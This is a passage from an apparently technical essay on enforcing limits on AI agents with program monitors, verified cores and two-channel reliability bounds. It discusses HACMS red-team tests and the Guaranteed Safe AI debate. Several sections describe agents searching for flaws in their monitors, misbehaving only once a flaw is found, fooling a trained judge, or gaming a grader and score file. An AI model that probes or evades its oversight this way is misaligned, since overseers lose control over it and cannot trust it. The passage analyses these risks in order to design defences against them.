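2. If a partial run breaks the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation in the hope of a later repair.
3. Every run that breaks the policy has already done so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties. For example, to enforce "send no messages after reading a file", the monitor has to store only whether the program has read a file.

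The rule "the output reveals nothing about the hidden answers" fails the first condition because checking it requires knowing what the program would have written if the answers had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as stopping all output after the program opens the answer file. Tether's confidentiality labels work this way, though they also block some legitimate runs.

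A requirement that the agent eventually finishes fails the third condition, because at every moment the agent might still finish later. In Schneider's example, a monitor can stop a shop from doing anything except serving a customer who has paid, but it can't guarantee the service, because the shop can do nothing.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. The rule "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the file" is violated at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent the violation by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. The monitor can enforce the rule if the limit is measured in program steps instead of seconds.

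The theorem gives an upper limit on what such a monitor can do. To reach that limit, the monitor must see every relevant step, and the program must not be able to change the monitor. Moon and Varshney's effect exclusivity is a version of the first requirement.

### What changing the actions adds

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others, as well as stop the program. Such a monitor can report an action to the program as successful while holding it back. It releases the stored actions once the whole sequence has become acceptable, much as a database saves a transaction only when it is complete.

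A program may break a policy only temporarily, as when an airline agent cancels a booking before making its replacement. A monitor that can only stop the agent has to forbid the cancellation, but one that can hold actions back can delay it instead.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that these monitors can enforce almost any policy in a class they call renewal properties. In this class, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to an acceptable state. The class includes every safety property and some requirements that something good eventually happens.

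One example policy is that any program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor enforces this by holding back all of the program's actions until it performs one. If the program never does, none of its actions take effect, and doing nothing satisfies the policy. In practice, the monitor guarantees that no action takes effect without an audit. This is useful but weaker than the policy's wording suggests, because the audit may never happen.

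The method also fails for actions that need a real response from outside. For example, a monitor can't hold back an email until the reply arrives, because there will be no reply until the email is sent. It also can't safely delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens. Even in theory, these monitors can't enforce a requirement that a program eventually terminates.

A monitor could insert the missing actions itself, but it would have to know how to do an arbitrary task to finish it. Simplex's backup controller can take over because stopping a car is much easier than driving it well.

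The table uses these results to sort some requirements for an agent. It assumes that the monitor sees every action and that the agent can't alter the monitor.

| Requirement | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never writes to the score file | Yes, by blocking the write | The violation is a single visible action |
| The agent uploads nothing after opening a secret file | Yes, by blocking the upload | The monitor has to remember only one fact |
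| The agent doesn't cancel a flight without a replacement | Yes, by holding the cancellation back | The airline can receive the cancellation later |
| The agent's output reveals nothing about the hidden answers | Only through a stricter rule | It depends on runs that didn't happen |
| The agent finishes within ten minutes | No, but the harness can reject late work | Nothing can stop the clock |
| The task gets done | No | At any moment the agent might still finish |
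| The answer is honest | No | It depends on what the agent takes to be true, which its actions may not show |

Correctness is different from honesty. "The grader never returns a score other than the number of correct answers" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by counting the correct answers before releasing the score. That monitor is a second grader, so it helps only if it is more reliable than the first. Usually no program can compute the right answer for an essay or a piece of advice, but the monitor can still check narrower facts, such as whether every quotation appears in the document it cites.

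### A helicopter with an attacker aboard

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) tested a fixed core against professional attackers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the programme in 2012, and the aircraft project finished in 2017. *DARPA's HACMS Program* (Fisher) describes how researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter and how Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

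At the start, a red team of attackers could take over an aircraft remotely. The researchers then rebuilt the critical software. They analysed a formal model of the system's architecture, wrote components in languages that rule out common security faults, and used seL4 to separate the parts. Much of the other software on board was not formally verified.

The red team, from the research firm Draper and the security-testing firm AIS, attacked the quadcopter's software at the end of each 18-month phase. By May 2016 it had not broken into anything the project had built, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016).

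The helicopter test was more demanding because the attackers didn't have to break in first. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a timeline by the group behind seL4, records that in August 2015 the red team started with access to an untrusted copy of Linux, running in the virtual machine that handled the camera. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that the attackers could disrupt the camera but could not reach the flight controls or the encryption. At the end of the programme, DARPA repeated the test in flight with two pilots aboard.

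This is good evidence for a fixed core, because starting inside a compartment tests the separation itself. A learning agent that runs its own code in a sandbox is in a similar position. In the same article, Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins said the team had proofs that its systems contained no exploitable vulnerabilities. That claim is too strong, because the proofs depend on the hardware and on a correct list of permitted channels, and they didn't cover all the software.

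A later public contest provides less evidence, because the event was short and the account comes from the developers themselves. Gernot (2021), writing to the seL4 mailing list for the team that had helped secure the quadcopter, announced that the attackers had been defeated at the DEF CON hacker conference.

HACMS kept the attackers away from the flight controls, which is a safety property, but it could not make the camera's pictures accurate. If the flight software had steered by those pictures, an attacker could have misled it through a permitted channel, just as the nine-value submission reaches the grader through one. The approach works when separating the parts provides all the protection an engineer wants.

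### The two-channel bound

Proofs and red-team tests still leave some chance that the core has a flaw. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how to combine that chance with the reliability of the component the core backs up. Their work grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system had two channels, either of which could shut down the reactor alone. One had about 100,000 lines of software and had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor must shut down). The other was hard-wired and much simpler.

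Engineers can't normally multiply the failure rates of two channels to find how often both will fail together. A demand that causes one channel to fail is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands may therefore fail together much more often than once in a million.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simple channel. Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and q the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. The argument then has three steps:

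1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect channel never fails. So a system failure requires the complex channel to fail and the simple one to be imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel, which is that it fails every time the complex one does.
3. Imperfection belongs to the design as a whole and not to any particular demand. If p and q are known, a failure of the complex channel on one demand gives no information about whether the simple channel has a flaw, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

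The result is

P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ p × q

If p is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the system fails on at most 0.00001 of demands, or one in 100,000.

Nobody knows p and q exactly, and the same misunderstanding of the requirements could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such common causes, which gives a limit of about C + p × q. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim less than 0.00001 for common-cause faults. With that value for C, the limit in the example doubles to 0.00002.

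The report extends the argument to a complex system watched by a simple monitor, a setup closer to an agent with a core. The overall failure rate is at most q times the complex part's failure rate, again with an allowance for anything the two parts share. A monitor can also raise false alarms, so the full risk calculation includes their consequences.

The choice of what to monitor also matters. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge had calculated the right pump commands but could not send them. There was a backup warning, but the display would show it only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a monitor checking the computers against their own requirements would have missed the problem, because those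 requirements were wrong. A monitor that checked the fuel level in the tanks feeding the engines could have caught it. Likewise, the rules in an agent's core should cover outside effects, such as changes to the score file, as well as whether each part of the harness follows its own specification.

### When the complex channel looks for the flaw

In the two-channel argument, p describes randomly chosen demands. Unlike a fuel computer, an agent may search for situations that would defeat its monitor if getting past the core brings more reward. Here, the complex channel fails when the agent attempts something outside its limits, so an agent that attempts this at every opportunity has a p of 1, and the bound becomes 1 × q, or 0.01.

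The consequences over a long run are worse than the change from 0.00001 to 0.01 suggests. Over a million demands, there is a 99% chance in both cases that the core is perfect and nothing goes wrong. If the core is imperfect, an ordinary complex channel could cause about 1,000 failures, while an agent that has found the flaw could cause a million. Running the system for longer doesn't average this out, because all the demands go to the same core.

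The argument can also fail while p stays small, if an agent misbehaves only after it finds a flaw in its core. Tests with a sound core would record no attempts, so an assessor might estimate p as close to zero. But the third step of the argument requires that misbehaviour give no information about the core, and this agent's misbehaviour shows that the core has a flaw. The chance of failure can still be as high as 0.01, however small the estimate of p. Multiplying by p is therefore unsafe for any agent that can probe its core, which leaves a limit of about C + q.

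This limit is still useful, because ordinary attacks don't change q. If the core has no flaw, the agent can't create one by searching longer. The limit is also pessimistic, since the agent may never find a flaw that exists. But q can depend on the agent if the agent helped write the core, its specification or its proof, as Claude models did for PocketFlow.

Estimating q is hard because it describes a single design, and no number of successful tests directly shows that the design is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby treat q as an expert's degree of belief, based on how simple the component is, how thoroughly it has been tested and what has been proved about it. They consider incorrect formal specifications the main danger. They also say that if a final assessment finds a fault, the claim of perfection is lost and engineers must replace the whole channel. By that standard, repairs during development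 are acceptable, but repairing a core after each successful attack doesn't restore the claim.

### What a judging core would have to check

A fixed core can have a small q because its rule is short. To prove a judging core correct, someone would first have to define reasonable behaviour. Amodei and colleagues consider several possible definitions in their discussion of harmful side effects, and each has a serious flaw:

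| Possible rule | Problem |
|---|---|
| Keep the world close to its starting state | The agent would resist changes that other people make |
| Keep it close to what would have happened if the agent had been passive | Suddenly doing nothing can cause harm, for example if a robot is carrying a heavy box |
| Limit how precisely the agent can control the future | A button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as only one bit of control, because the agent can only press it or not |

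An engineer could write a program for any of these rules and prove that the program does what the rule requires. The core would then reliably enforce the whole rule, including the flaw in it.

The alternative is to train a model on examples to recognise reasonable behaviour. Network verification can't establish that the model is right, because verification would also need a written specification. An agent can also learn to fool the model, as happened with the grader in *Gaia2*.

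### The case for Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a way to give the core a precise specification. A system would need three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

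If certainty is impossible, the proof can put an upper limit on the probability of harm. It has the same structure as Russell and colleagues' theorems, with the world model among the assumptions φ and the safety specification as the requirement ψ.

The water tank's shield is a small example. The tank's flow rates are the world model, the limits on its water level are the specification, and the program that computes the shield is the verifier. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want to apply the same structure to much more capable systems.

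The main argument for the proposal is that it replaces judging the agent's reasons with calculating consequences. The verifier could check a plan or a small controller that the agent proposes, without analysing the large network that produced it. The proof would also cover situations that no tester thought of, and a regulator could read and dispute its assumptions.

### Dickson's objections and a reply

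Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that such guarantees will not be available for the threats people worry about most. He points out that a proof is about symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to derive what will happen. Even with complete rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to apply them.

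Nora Ammann, who co-authored the proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that a proof can't give certainty about the real world, because its guarantee is relative to the world model. But she argues that such guarantees can still be valuable, as they are elsewhere in engineering, and that a world model doesn't have to describe everything.

The objection that proofs are only about symbols applies to every proof about a physical system, including those behind Simplex, so it can't rule out the proposal by itself. The guarantee depends on how much reality can differ from the model. For the braking car, the main uncertainty is the deceleration. Engineers can measure it and assume a value low enough for the wettest road, without modeling road conditions in detail.

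Dickson's point about complexity is stronger. For example, a machine that makes DNA to order might be required never to make anything dangerous. Proving that a new sequence is harmless could require predicting its effects in a human body, which no available model can do. An engineer could avoid the prediction by limiting the machine to an approved list of sequences. A fixed core can enforce that rule, but the proof would show only that each sequence it makes is on the list. Experts would still have to decide which sequences are harmless, and the machine could not make a useful new one until they had approved it.

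Dickson also doubts that progress in AI will help with the modelling soon enough. The machine-written proofs of 2026 show that AI can now work on a scale that would have been impractical when he wrote. But those proofs are about software, where the instruction set has a written definition. They don't show that AI can accurately model a cell or a society, which was his main concern.

An agent that searches for plans the verifier will accept may exploit errors in the world model, as Sims's swimming creatures exploited errors in his physics simulator. Among many plans that pass, the ones that look best may be those for which the model is most wrong. A cautious model reduces this danger because it allows for a range of outcomes, so the proof is unsafe only if reality falls outside that range. Engineers can check the range for a water tank, but nobody knows how to check it for an agent that persuades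 people or runs a company.

Guaranteed Safe AI is therefore plausible where a short list of physical quantities determines safety, but it is so far unsupported as a way to verify open-ended judgement. A trained judge can still be useful alongside a fixed core. Schneider observes that forbidding additional runs never breaks a safety property, so an engineer can add a judge that may refuse actions but can't approve anything the fixed core forbids. The fixed rule still applies if the agent fools the judge, though the agent gets less done if the judge is too cautious. If the judge could grant exceptions to the rule, it would become part of the trusted base, and the agent could break the rule just by fooling the judge.
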